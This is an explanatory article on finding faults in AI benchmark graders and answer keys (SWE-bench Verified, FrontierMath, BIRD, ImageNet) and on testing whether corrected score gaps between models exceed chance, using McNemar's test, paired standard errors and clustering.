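Graders for code run tests, and the usual fault is in what the tests check. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, choosing those that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found material faults in 59.4% of the tasks:

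| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow: they require one particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests too wide: they check behaviour the task doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| **Total** | **59.4%** | **82** |

One of the narrow cases is the `get_annotation` item, pylint-4551. A user had complained that a tool for drawing diagrams of a Python program's classes ignored type hints, which are notes in the code that specify what kind of value a variable holds. If the code declares `a: str = None`, the diagram should show `a : String`. A programmer could add this in many ways, and the human repair happens to use a new function called `get_annotation` for part of it.

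The test file imports the function `get_annotation` before any test runs, so if a model's repair lacks that function, none of the tests in the file can check the diagram. The repair gets the same mark as one that does nothing, even if the tool now reads type hints. The mark alone doesn't reveal this problem, but the test log contains the line "cannot import name 'get_annotation'". A checker can then run the repaired tool on the user's example to see whether it reads type hints.

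The tests for sympy-18199 are too broad. The human repair fixed three problems in a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic, but the task describes only one. Models often fixed that one correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that o3 found difficult. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, but OpenAI didn't examine the 362 tasks outside the audit. Some of those may have tests so weak that o3 passed them with a bad repair. OpenAI also didn't regrade any model's repairs, so the audit doesn't show whether the gap between any two models would shrink, grow or reverse.

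Narrow tests are a bigger problem when a model has seen the human-written fix in training, because it may have memorized a name that the tests require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which isn't explicitly specified in the task. The model's written reasoning includes a note that Django may have added this parameter around version 4.1.

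OpenAI then gave GPT-5 the tasks and their solutions and had it question three other models to see what they remembered. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact human repair from a fragment of one task. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from another repair word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identification number, recited details of the task and its repair. All three had therefore seen at least some of the tasks, but the test doesn't show which had seen the most or how much this raised their scores. OpenAI also found evidence that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen.

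If two models both write working repairs, the one that remembers the human-written repair can pass a narrow test that the other fails. Removing such tests would reduce this advantage, but remembering the repair can also help on sound tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores.

Adding tests can catch bad repairs that passed the original tests, but the new tests may be too narrow. Yu and colleagues inspected the tests they had generated for SWE-bench Verified and, in 53 of the 500 tasks, had to correct tests that enforced details of the human repair.

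Even a modest improvement in the grader can erase a small lead. *UTBoost* (2025) added tests to the same benchmark and fixed the program that reads the test results, which exposed 169 bad repairs that had passed. Amazon's coding agent had led the leaderboard with 55%, ahead of an agent called devlo with 54.2%. With the improved grader, both scored 53.6%. Amazon's agent lost a net seven marks and devlo lost three, which erased Amazon's four-mark lead.

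### Swapping the grader

Anyone with both models' saved outputs can test how much the score gap depends on the grader by marking all the outputs again with a second grader and listing every mark that changes. The second grader should work differently from the first. For example, it could be a program that compares formulas instead of text, or a judge model from another company. If the original grader is a judge model, running it twice is also useful because some marks may change by chance.

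In the invented 500-item benchmark, A leads B by 420 to 410. Suppose a second grader changes 26 marks:

| Change | A's answers | B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong to right | 6 | 15 |
| Right to wrong | 2 | 3 |

A change favours A if A gains a mark or B loses one, so 6 + 3 = 9 changes favour A and 15 + 2 = 17 favour B. A's lead falls by eight, from ten items to two.

Changed marks have to be counted separately for each model. *HyperBrowseComp* (2026), a benchmark for agents that search the web, had eight systems judge their own answers to 423 questions each. When Gemini 3.7 Flash marked the same answers, only 23 of 3,384 marks changed, 20 of them from wrong to right. This is reassuring about self-judging on short, clear answers. But if all 20 had belonged to one system, its score would have risen by 4.7 points, so the total alone can't show that the ranking would stay the same.

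A swap shows that the graders disagree, but not which one is right. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) compares the model Qwen3-8B before and after training that made its reasoning shorter. Three graders marked the same outputs on 500 mathematics problems:

| Grader | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Looks for a line beginning "Answer:" and compares text | 18.55% | 84.97% |
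| Also accepts boxed answers and compares text | 78.15% | 85.70% |
| Math-Verify, which compares mathematical meaning | 96.35% | 93.00% |

Training appears to have improved the model enormously under the first grader but harmed it slightly under Math-Verify. After training, the model wrote fractions more plainly and more often used the "Answer:" line that the prompt asked for, which suited the simpler graders. It took reading the outputs to discover that Math-Verify, which looked like the best grader, missed some answers on that line, especially words such as "north". Adding a second search for these answers gave the trained model another 3.2 points and the original at most 0.7, so the original's lead shrank from 3.4 points to less than one.

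The checker should therefore read every output whose mark changed, or a random sample if there are too many, with the model names and both graders' verdicts hidden. It can also help to read some items from the disagreement set whose marks stayed the same. Two graders that use the same faulty key, or two test suites that omit the same case, will give the same wrong mark, so swapping one for the other won't reveal the error.

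## Recomputing the gap and testing it against chance

After the reviewers reach their verdicts, the checker rescores both models and tests whether the new gap is larger than chance would produce. For each faulty item, the checker can re-mark the answers the models already gave, drop the item, or repair the question and run the models again, and these choices can determine which model leads.

### Re-marking, dropping and re-running

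Re-marking works well when an item's question is clear but its answer key is wrong or its grader is faulty. The models answered the intended question, so their old outputs are still good evidence.

Dropping items suits questions that have no defensible answer. It discards evidence when the question is sound and only the key is wrong, though people also use it then because it is quick and looks neutral. In the invented 500-item benchmark, re-marking the 21 faulty items turned A's lead of ten into a lead of eight for B. Dropping the same 21 items removes 12 of the 40 that only A got right, 3 of the 30 that only B got right, and 6 that both got wrong. That leaves 28 items that only A got right and 27 that only B got right, so A leads by one on 479 items. Dropping removes the marks that the models gained by matching a wrong key, but it doesn't restore the marks they lost for correct answers,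 which were 13 for B and 4 for A.

A badly worded question usually needs rewriting and new runs, because the old answers were to the original wording. Chance affects the new results, so both models need the same number of new attempts under the same settings. This is impossible if a developer has withdrawn one of the models.

### The FrontierMath Tier 4 correction

Epoch AI, a research group that tests AI models, both re-marked answers and re-ran tests in January 2026. Its benchmark FrontierMath includes a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems called Tier 4. Scores cover the 48 problems that are not public, so each is worth 2.1 points. *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the group found faults in two problems while evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro.

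The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes how Epoch handled the two faulty problems. One had a faulty grader, so Epoch re-marked the solutions from earlier runs. GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.2 at three reasoning settings and GPT-5 Pro had all solved that problem. The other had an error in its statement. Epoch corrected it and re-ran the problem, but only for models that had scored above 10% on Tier 4. GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at its "high" setting solved the corrected version.

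The 10% rule treats two models alike if both are above the threshold, but favours the stronger one if only one is. Ten percent of 48 is 4.8, so a model with five solved problems got another chance at the faulty one and a model with four did not. This can widen the gap between them by one problem. The effect is probably small, because most of the re-run models failed the corrected problem and a weaker model would be even less likely to solve it. Still, one problem can matter near the top of the table, where The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* gave Gemini 3 Pro 19% and GPT-5.2 at its "xhigh" setting 17%, which is nine problems against eight.

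Epoch had made a similar selection in November 2025, when it raised the limit on how much text a model could use per problem tenfold and re-ran only some recent, high-performing models. Comparing one of those with an older model therefore mixes differences in ability with differences in the text limit.

The January changelog also covers a misstated public problem. Epoch AI corrected the wording but did not change the scores, because the public problems are only illustrative. Several models had correctly answered the problem as misstated, so Epoch could have kept the wording, changed the answer key and re-marked the old answers without new runs. All these changes were minor compared with the June 2026 revision, in which Epoch addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems.

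### McNemar's test

If the verdicts are right, B leads by eight on the 500 items after correction. As Kotawala (2026) points out in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, a gap on exactly these items is a fixed quantity that needs no significance test. A test is for the wider claim that B would also lead on other items like these.

The usual test for right-or-wrong marks is *McNemar's test*, which uses only the discordant items. Let *b* be the number that only A got right and *c* the number that only B got right. If neither model is better, each discordant item is equally likely to favour either one, like the toss of a coin. The test asks how often *n* = *b* + *c* tosses would split at least as unevenly as the observed counts. With *m* as the smaller of *b* and *c*, the exact version is

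*p* = 2 × [C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *m*)] / 2<sup>*n*</sup>

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items out of *n*. If *b* and *c* are equal, *p* is 1. By convention, a *p* below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

Before correction, A led B 40 to 30 on the discordant items, those that only one model answered correctly. Seventy coin tosses give 30 or fewer heads about 14% of the time, and doubling that to allow for a lead in either direction gives *p* ≈ 0.28. After correction, B leads 40 to 32 and *p* ≈ 0.41. Neither lead is large enough to establish which model is better. With 70 discordant items, A would have needed to lead 44 to 26, or by 3.6 points on the benchmark score, to reach significance.

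The evidence that the benchmark's faults favoured A is much stronger. Of the 21 corrections, 17 moved the gap against A and 4 in A's favour. If faults affected both models evenly, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. A checker could therefore report that the original marks were biased towards A, while admitting that nobody knows which model is better.

The exact test produces fewer false alarms than the 5% it nominally allows. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated its false-alarm rate in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs, and it never exceeded 3.7%. They recommend the *mid-p* version, which subtracts the probability of the exact split observed from the p-value. Its false-alarm rate stayed below 5% in every scenario, and it detects real differences more often than the exact test. In the 500-item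 example, the mid-p value is about 0.24 before correction and 0.35 after.

The choice between versions of the test occasionally decides whether a result counts as significant. Kotawala compared two older open models, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, on HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark with 10,042 items. Gemma alone was right on 295 items and Llama alone on 249. The exact test gives *p* = 0.054, while a common approximation gives 0.049. A claim that depends on this choice is weak whichever version is used.

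On a small benchmark, the strength of the evidence for even a large lead can depend on which problems each model solved. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 Tier 4 problems and Gemini 3 Pro had solved nine, a lead of 12.5 points. Epoch reported that models had previously solved 13 problems between them, and that GPT-5.2 Pro solved all but two of these. Gemini can therefore have solved at most two problems that GPT-5.2 Pro missed, so the problems that only one of the two models solved split 6–0 (exact *p* = 0.03), 7–1 (*p* = 0.07) or 8–2 (*p* = 0.11) in GPT-5.2 Pro's favor. The split can't be determined from the two percentages alone.

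### The paired standard error

A *p*-value gives no idea of how large the true gap might be. For that, the checker needs the standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary from one set of *N* similar items to another:

standard error = √[(*b* + *c*) − (*b* − *c*)² / *N*] / *N*

*Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* uses this expression in a confidence interval comparing two medical tests on the same patients. The gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives an approximate 95% confidence interval.

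| | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Only A right, only B right | 40, 30 | 32, 40 |
| Gap | A by 2.0 points | B by 1.6 points |
| Standard error | 1.67 points | 1.70 points |
| 95% interval | B by 1.3 to A by 5.3 | A by 1.7 to B by 4.9 |

Both intervals include zero, and they overlap substantially. Correcting the marks moved the estimate but hardly changed its precision, because the number of discordant items stayed nearly the same.

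*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes this paired approach for language models. The alternative is to calculate a separate error for each model's score and combine the two as if the models had answered different questions. In the example, that gives an error of 2.4 points instead of 1.7, because it ignores that the same items tend to be easy or hard for both models.

Readers who have only the scores can still estimate the paired standard error of the gap. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that, across many benchmarks, it was close to the ordinary standard error of one model's score, √[score × (1 − score) / *N*]. For A's original 84%, this formula gives 1.64 points, close to the 1.67 from the full table. The estimate can be far off when the two models are near copies of each other.

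In Kotawala's MMLU-Pro data, two pairs of models had similar gaps but very different numbers of discordant items. The models then ranked second and third, both from the same family, differed by 1.7 points and had 360 discordant items, split 284 to 76. Those ranked fifth and sixth differed by 1.9 points and had 3,134 discordant items, split 1,680 to 1,454. The standard errors of the gaps are 0.16 and 0.46 points, so the evidence for the 1.7-point gap is much stronger, even though that gap is slightly smaller.

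### How many items a gap needs

A non-significant gap may mean that the models are about equally good or that the benchmark is too small to tell. Kotawala suggests reporting how many items it would take to detect a gap of the observed size:

*N*\* = 7.85 × [(*b* + *c*) / *N* − gap²] / gap²

Here the gap is expressed as a fraction, so a two-point gap is 0.02. The constant 7.85 corresponds to a 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a true gap that large. The *resolution ratio* is *N* / *N*\*, and Kotawala calls a gap unresolved when the ratio is below 1.

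Resolving the original two-point lead would take about 2,740 items, so the 500-item benchmark has a resolution ratio of 0.18. Resolving B's corrected lead would take about 4,400. Kotawala acknowledges that for a single pair of models, the ratio only restates the test result. It does set a stricter standard, because a gap must be 2.8 standard errors wide to count as resolved but only 1.96 to count as significant. A low ratio doesn't show that the models are equal, but here it shows that the benchmark is far too small for checking a few more keys to resolve the comparison.

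Kotawala applied the ratio to 40 comparisons between five older open models on four tests, and 11 were unresolved. These included all seven gaps of two points or less, four of the ten gaps between two and five points, and none of the 23 larger gaps. On MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 items, four of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the top ten were unresolved.

Comparing many models is likely to make some gaps look significant by luck. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models answering 400 questions. In 19% of the simulations, at least one of the six pairs showed a significant difference. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of pairs. Among six real models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions, five of the 15 gaps were significant without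 the correction and three with it.

The divisor is the number of pairs that somebody could have reported. If a checker looks through a leaderboard of six models and inspects only the pair whose order seems suspicious, the divisor is still 15, because six models form 15 pairs.

### Repeated runs

Most language models give different answers when run again. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six Tier 4 problems in a run through its website and six in a second run through Epoch's own software, but eight different problems across the two runs. The results therefore differed on four problems, two solved only in the first run and two only in the second, although the different set-ups may explain some of that. In the first run, GPT-5 Pro had beaten Gemini 2.5 Deep Think by one problem, a gap that Epoch described as not statistically significant.

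Wang divides the uncertainty in a gap into two parts. *Prediction noise* comes from a model answering the same item differently on different runs. *Data noise* comes from the benchmark containing these items and not others. Averaging over *K* runs of each model reduces only the first:

variance of the gap = (data variance + prediction variance / *K*) / *N*

Suppose that in the 500-item example prediction noise alone would give a standard error of 1.50 points, and data noise alone would give 0.74. Because variances add, the total standard error is 1.67. Five runs of each model would lower it to 1.00 and twenty would lower it to 0.81, but no number of runs could bring it below the 0.74 that comes from data noise.

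Wang found that prediction noise is usually the larger part of the noise when models are compared item by item, so averaging repeated runs can reduce the total a lot. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the gap between two typical models must be about 11 points to be statistically significant if the analysis ignores pairing and uses one run. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

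Lowering a model's *temperature*, the setting that controls how random its answers are, is no substitute. On the code-reasoning benchmark CRUXEval, Wang found about the same total noise at low and high temperature, but most of it was data noise at low temperature and prediction noise at high temperature. Mandujano Reyes repeats Miller's advice never to adjust the temperature to reduce variance, because people want to know how the model performs at the setting they will use.

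With several runs, a model's mark on an item is the fraction of runs it got right, so McNemar's test no longer applies. The checker instead calculates the difference between the two models' average marks on each item. If A was right in four runs of five and B in two, the difference is 0.4. The standard error of the gap is the standard deviation of these differences divided by √*N*. *N* is the number of items, so it is still 500 after five runs. Treating the results as 2,500 separate items would make the gap look far more certain than it is.

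Repeated runs also give reviewers more answers to read. A corrected answer key applies to every run, but a decision to credit one answer doesn't apply to a different answer from another run. Reviewers need to check the same runs for both models.

The comparison also depends on how the runs are combined. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that ten extra runs of GPT-5.4 at its "xhigh" setting scored 38% on Tier 4, counting a problem as solved if any run solved it. GPT-5.4 Pro also scored 38%, but on the ordinary measure, so the equal scores do not mean that the two performed equally well.

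### Items that belong together

The formulas so far assume that each item gives separate evidence. Questions about the same passage don't, because a model that misreads the passage may fail them all. A group of such questions is called a *cluster*. According to Mandujano Reyes, Miller found that allowing for clusters made the standard errors of scores on some real benchmarks up to three times as large.

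For a gap, what counts is whether the difference between the models is similar within a cluster. Kotawala multiplies the number of items needed by the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (average cluster size − 1) × intra-cluster correlation

The intra-cluster correlation is near 0 if A's advantage is spread evenly across the clusters, and rises as the advantage becomes concentrated in a few. When clusters are large, even a small correlation can greatly raise the number of items needed to detect a gap. The fourth- and fifth-ranked models on MMLU-Pro differed by 6.6 points, which would take 433 items to detect if clustering were ignored. But much of that gap came from particular subjects. With the 14 subjects as clusters of about 859 items each, the correlation was 0.036 and the design effect about 31, so detecting the gap would take 13,621 items, more than MMLU-Pro has. Across the top ten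 models, clustering by subject raised the number of unresolved neighbouring pairs from four to six out of nine.

That result depends on what counts as a cluster. Splitting each subject in half left five pairs unresolved, while grouping items by difficulty left all nine unresolved. The result also depends on the claim being made. The 14 subjects need to be treated as a sample when predicting how the models would rank on other subjects, but not when comparing the models across these 14, which are all in the data already. It is easier to justify treating passages, code projects and question templates as samples, since a benchmark's makers could plainly have chosen others.

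A checker can avoid the formula by *resampling*. The checker draws as many whole clusters as the benchmark contains, at random and with repeats allowed, then recalculates the corrected gap. After several thousand repetitions, the range of the middle 95% of the gaps is a 95% confidence interval. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, uses this method for grouped items and for repeated answers to the same question.

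Grading errors also come in clusters. If a grader marks every answer written with cents as wrong, one decision about that rule may change thirty marks, and those changes together count as a single piece of evidence about which model the benchmark favours.

### When the reviewers read only a sample

A sampled audit adds a second source of error, because the unread items may need corrections that the sample didn't represent. This error and the ordinary chance variation between sets of items combine as variances:

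total standard error = √(audit error² + item error²)

In the 500-item example, a sample of 30 disagreements has an audit error of about 10 items. This combines with an item error of about 8.5 items to give a total error of about 13 items, or 2.6 points. Reading the other 60 disagreements would remove the audit error but leave the item error.

On a larger benchmark, the audit can be the main source of uncertainty. If the audit samples 300 of 3,000 MMLU-Pro disagreements and faults are as common as in the example, the audit error is 1.0 point and the item error is 0.4, which combine to 1.1. Reducing the audit error to 0.4 would require reading about 1,230 questions.

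McNemar's test gives the wrong answer if the checker corrects only the sampled items. The table then mixes corrected and uncorrected marks, and its gap falls between the original gap and the fully corrected one.

### Items that nobody could decide

Reviewers will leave some items undecided, and the simplest honest treatment is to count them in several ways. Suppose six of the discordant items in the corrected 500-item table are ambiguous, and the answer key matches B's reading on five and A's on one.

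| Treatment of the six items | Only A right | Only B right | Lead | Exact *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the key | 32 | 40 | B by 8 | 0.41 |
| Accept both readings | 31 | 35 | B by 4 | 0.71 |
| Drop the items | 31 | 35 | B by 4 | 0.71 |
| Decide all for B | 31 | 41 | B by 10 | 0.29 |
| Decide all for A | 37 | 35 | A by 2 | 0.91 |

The last two rows are extremes that no sensible reviewer would adopt, but they show the most that the ambiguous items could change the gap. Neither model leads in every row, so the ambiguous items could decide which one ranks higher. The main result still uses the rule chosen in advance, and the other rows show how much that result depends on the rule.

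Missing answers need the same treatment. Epoch marked three of Gemini 3 Pro's 48 Tier 4 problems as wrong because technical errors kept the runs from finishing. That rule is reasonable for a leaderboard, but if Gemini had solved all three, GPT-5.2 Pro's lead would have been three problems instead of six.

### A real case: o3-mini and GPT-4o

*A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* gives enough detail to recalculate a real comparison. The two models labelled 200 statements as for a minimum wage, against it, or no argument. GPT-4o led by 84.5% to 82.5%. It alone was correct on 15 statements and the other model alone was correct on 11, which gives an exact *p* of about 0.56.

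The researchers' review of the 46 records on which at least one model had differed from the key produced these verdicts:

| Verdict | o3-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Model right, key wrong | 10 | 13 |
| Both wrong, third label right | 4 | 1 |
| Model wrong, key right | 21 | 17 |
| **Total** | **35** | **31** |

They attribute GPT-4o's better result to caution. The model chose "no argument" more often, and this was often right because a statement taken out of its discussion didn't show which side it supported.

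Adding the 10 and 13 restored marks gives 87.5% for o3-mini and 91% for GPT-4o. The researchers mention these figures but call them premature, because the annotators may also have been wrong on items where the models agreed with them. A model should lose a mark for each item where it agreed with a wrong annotation.

Some of those missing debits are on records the researchers had already read. On 26 of the 46, one model differed from the key and the other matched it. The researchers didn't calculate the effect of these debits, but their published counts are enough to work out most of it.

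Let *W* be the number of wrong keys among the 46 records. o3-mini differed from 10 + 4 = 14 of them, and GPT-4o differed from 13 + 1 = 14. Each model therefore matched *W* − 14 wrong keys and should lose that many marks. These equal losses cancel when the gap is computed, so GPT-4o's lead still grows from four records to seven, or 3.5 points, as the one-sided figures suggest.

The accuracies are less certain. If both models differed from the same 14 wrong keys, *W* is 14 and neither model loses any marks. Only 11 of GPT-4o's differences from the key were unique to it, so at least three of the 14 wrong keys it differed from must be on records where o3-mini also differed. *W* is therefore at most 14 + 14 − 3 = 25, and each model loses at most 11 marks.

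| | Original score | Credits only | Credits and debits |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 82.5% | 87.5% | 82% to 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 84.5% | 91% | 85.5% to 91% |
| GPT-4o's lead | 2.0 points | 3.5 points | 3.5 points |

Nobody reviewed the other 154 records. Both models matched the key there, so any errors in the key would lower both scores but leave the lead at seven records.

The two models have equal debits by coincidence. If GPT-4o had differed from 14 wrong keys and o3-mini from 20, GPT-4o would have had six more debits than o3-mini, almost enough to cancel GPT-4o's lead. Dropping the wrong-key records would also have changed the result, with GPT-4o leading by four records out of between 175 and 186, or about 2.2 points.

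Even the larger lead could easily be due to chance. After re-marking, the items that only one model answered correctly split somewhere between 14–7 and 19–12, depending on how the wrong answer keys overlap, so the exact *p* is between 0.19 and 0.28. The comparison also covers only one topic and one prompt.

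## Comparisons whose order changed after checking

GPT-4o stayed ahead of o3-mini after the minimum-wage labels were corrected. In several other published comparisons, corrections changed which system came out ahead, but the evidence is much stronger for some of these reversals than for others.

### ImageNet: a reversal that needs more wrong labels

An early ImageNet result is easy to mistake for a reversal. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examined ten widely used datasets for wrong labels. An algorithm flagged 5,440 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images because a model's predictions contradicted their labels, and five paid workers looked at each flagged image. For 2,916 images, about 6% of the validation set, fewer than three of the five workers supported the original label. For 1,428 of those, a majority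 chose the algorithm's suggested label instead.

The researchers then compared 34 image models. Correcting or removing the wrong labels didn't change the ranking on the whole set, but the order almost reversed on the 1,428 relabelled images alone. NASNet, a large network, ranked first on these images under the original labels and 29th under the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a small network, went from last to first.

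The paper's best-known claim, which combines these two findings, is that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels if originally mislabelled images became 6% more prevalent. The 6% means percentage points, so the share of such images would have to roughly triple, from 2.9% to about 9%. The researchers simulated higher prevalence by removing correctly labelled images at random. Reaching 9% that way would require removing about 32,600 of some 47,100.

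If *s* is the share of mislabelled images, a model's corrected accuracy is a weighted average:

corrected accuracy = *s* × accuracy on mislabelled images + (1 − *s*) × accuracy on the other images

The two models tie at *s* = 9%, so ResNet-18's lead on the mislabelled images must be about ten times ResNet-50's lead on the others (91 / 9 ≈ 10). At the 2.9% that the researchers confirmed in ImageNet, ResNet-18's advantage offsets only about 30% of ResNet-50's lead, so ResNet-50 stays in front. The order could reverse on datasets with many more wrong labels.

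The result is limited even as a warning. The algorithm used a ResNet-50's predictions to flag the images and suggest new labels, which may favour models that make similar predictions. It also missed many errors. When experts checked a sample of unflagged images, 3.2% had one clearly better label. Counting those would raise the share of mislabelled images to between 5% and 6%, still below 9%. The paper makes a similar claim about two models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, but bases it on only 18 relabelled images.

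### Sixteen text-to-SQL agents

A later study of database benchmarks found large changes in ranking on the actual test items. Text-to-SQL agents turn a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the standard database language. Each item in the BIRD benchmark has a question, some hints about the data and a human-written query as the answer key. The grader runs both the agent's query and the key on the database and compares the results.

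Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed BIRD and a harder benchmark, Spider 2.0-Snow, in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*. First, an AI agent built on OpenAI's o3 tested each answer key with its own queries and wrote a report. Two of the four researchers then independently checked every item the agent had flagged, and all four discussed any disagreements. Finally, they looked for the same mistakes in other items about the same database and, for BIRD, added faults from an earlier audit. They found faults in 263 of 498 BIRD items (52.8%) and 76 of 121 Spider items (62.8%).

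Some of the faults are clear errors. One BIRD hint treats "K-12" as grades 1 to 12, although the K stands for kindergarten, and one Spider key swaps latitude and longitude. Others are ambiguities, such as a question about a "doctor's diagnosis" when two tables have a diagnosis column. An ambiguous item doesn't always produce a wrong mark, so these percentages overstate how many marks are wrong.

To measure the effect on rankings, the researchers drew 100 random items from BIRD's public development set of 1,534 and corrected 48 of them. They changed the key in 41, the question in 19 and the hints in 17. In six, they also changed the data, because a wrong query happened to return the right result. They then tested all 16 open-source agents from the leaderboard that they could run themselves. One version of the corrected items had new keys but the original questions and hints.

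| Agent | Original score (place) | Only keys corrected | Everything corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 73% (1) | 69% (13) | 71% (7) |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 71% (2) | 71% (7) | 69% (11) |
| GSR | 66% (4) | 75% (3) | 68% (13) |
| GenaSQL | 64% (6) | 75% (3) | 81% (1) |
| CHESS | 62% (7) | 80% (1) | 81% (1) |
| MAC-SQL | 58% (14) | 70% (10) | 75% (5) |
| SFT CodeS-15B | 56% (15) | 58% (15) | 52% (16) |

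After all the corrections, CHESS rose from seventh to a tie for first. MAC-SQL climbed nine places, while OpenSearch-SQL and GSR each fell nine. GSR fell even though its score rose by two points, because most of the other scores rose by much more.

CHESS gained 26 marks on corrected items. For 12 of these, the researchers had changed only the key. CHESS's original query agreed with the new key on 11 of the 12, so correct answers had been marked wrong under the old keys. Five of the 12 old keys lacked `DISTINCT`, the SQL keyword for counting each thing only once. One question asks what percentage of game cards without a power value exist in French. The old key combines the list of cards with a list of translations, which repeats each card once per language, and counts every repeat. This gives 13%, but counting each card once gives 48%.

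SFT CodeS-15B, which uses a smaller model trained for this task, had made the same slip as the key on two of those five items, so it lost two marks that CHESS gained. The paper lists the items on which each agent's marks changed, which makes it possible to trace how CHESS's lead over SFT CodeS-15B grew from 6 items to 29:

| Change after correction | Items | Change in CHESS's lead |
|---|---|---|
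| CHESS gained, CodeS lost | 9 | +18 |
| Only CHESS gained | 8 | +8 |
| Only CodeS lost | 2 | +2 |
| Only CHESS lost | 2 | −2 |
| Both gained | 9 | 0 |
| Both lost | 2 | 0 |
| Other marks CHESS lost | 3 | −3 |
| **Total** | | **+23** |

CHESS's score is three marks lower than the listed corrections would make it. Its answers may have varied between runs.

CodeS's score declined only partly because its earlier answers had matched incorrect answer keys. In six of the nine items where the two agents' marks swapped, the researchers had also changed the question or hints, so the agents were responding to different text. When only the keys were corrected, CodeS's score rose to 58%.

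Training may also have affected the gains. The four agents with models fine-tuned for text-to-SQL gained 2 points on average, compared with about 10 for the other twelve. Fine-tuning on human-written queries could teach a model the annotators' habits, including their mistakes. The AI reviewer may also have influenced the corrections. It was an OpenAI model, and the ten agents that run on OpenAI's GPT-4o gained 11 points on average, compared with 3 for the other six. Sixteen agents are too few to separate these explanations.

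### How much of the reshuffle could be chance?

The changes in rank exaggerate the differences between the agents, because 12 of the 16 originally scored between 56% and 65%. MAC-SQL, in 14th place, was only four items behind CHESS, in seventh. The largest changes also depend on what the researchers corrected. GSR ranks third if they correct only the answer keys and 13th if they correct everything.

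The reversal between CHESS and Contextual-SQL is much more robust. Contextual-SQL led by 11 points on the original items. In four versions of the corrections, including one where the AI reviewer supplied the new keys, it trailed CHESS by 9 to 13 points. If the corrections are right, CHESS did better on these 100 items.

It is less certain that CHESS would also do better on new items. By McNemar's test, its ten-item lead with everything corrected is significant only if the two agents differ in correctness on at most 20 of the 100 items, and that number can't be determined from the total scores. The corrections changed the lead between CHESS and CodeS on 24 items, 19 in CHESS's favour and 5 in CodeS's. This split (*p* ≈ 0.007) would be strong evidence that the faults affected the two agents unevenly if the pair had been chosen in advance, but Jin and colleagues chose it because these agents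 had the largest improvement and the largest decline. Sixteen agents form 120 pairs, so the Bonferroni threshold would be about 0.0004, which the result does not meet.

The paper also compares whole rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. The agents' order on the 100 original items correlates at 0.85 with their order on the full development set, so drawing only 100 items didn't change the ranking much. The correlation between their orders on the original and corrected versions of those 100 items is only 0.32.

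The corrections clearly changed the order more than the sampling did. But with 16 agents, the correlation of 0.32 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.7, so the orders before and after correction could be unrelated or fairly similar. The correlation of 0.85 is between two rankings that both depend on uncorrected keys, so it doesn't show that the corrected order would hold across all 1,534 items.

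### Can BIRD's hidden test set confirm the order?

BIRD's official ranking uses a separate test set with secret keys, but Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) argue in *SALUS* that this set may have the same faults. They read 200 random items from the development set and found faults in 68. Of the 68 faults, 47 remained in the revised set that BIRD's makers released in November 2025.

They then applied their detection system, SALUS, to the whole revised set. Four language models write their own query for each question, and SALUS combines several signals from these queries to decide whether the key is wrong. It flagged 37.2% of the items. On the 200 items that people had checked, it caught 86% of the faults and wrongly flagged 9% of the sound items. The estimated fault rate allows for both kinds of mistake:

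fault rate = (37.2% − 9%) / (86% − 9%) ≈ 37%

That is about 564 faulty items out of 1,534. If correcting each one moved the gap between two systems by two marks, with either direction equally likely, the total change in the gap would have a standard deviation of 2√564 / 1,534, or about 3.1 percentage points. On this basis, Zhou and colleagues treat any lead below 5.09 points as unresolved. The top system leads each of the next 20 by less than that.

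The threshold is too strict in that it doesn't account for the many items on which two systems give the same answer. It is also too lenient, because it is based on the assumption that faults favour neither system on average. For example, a missing `DISTINCT` penalises any agent that counts correctly, and such errors don't average out over more items.

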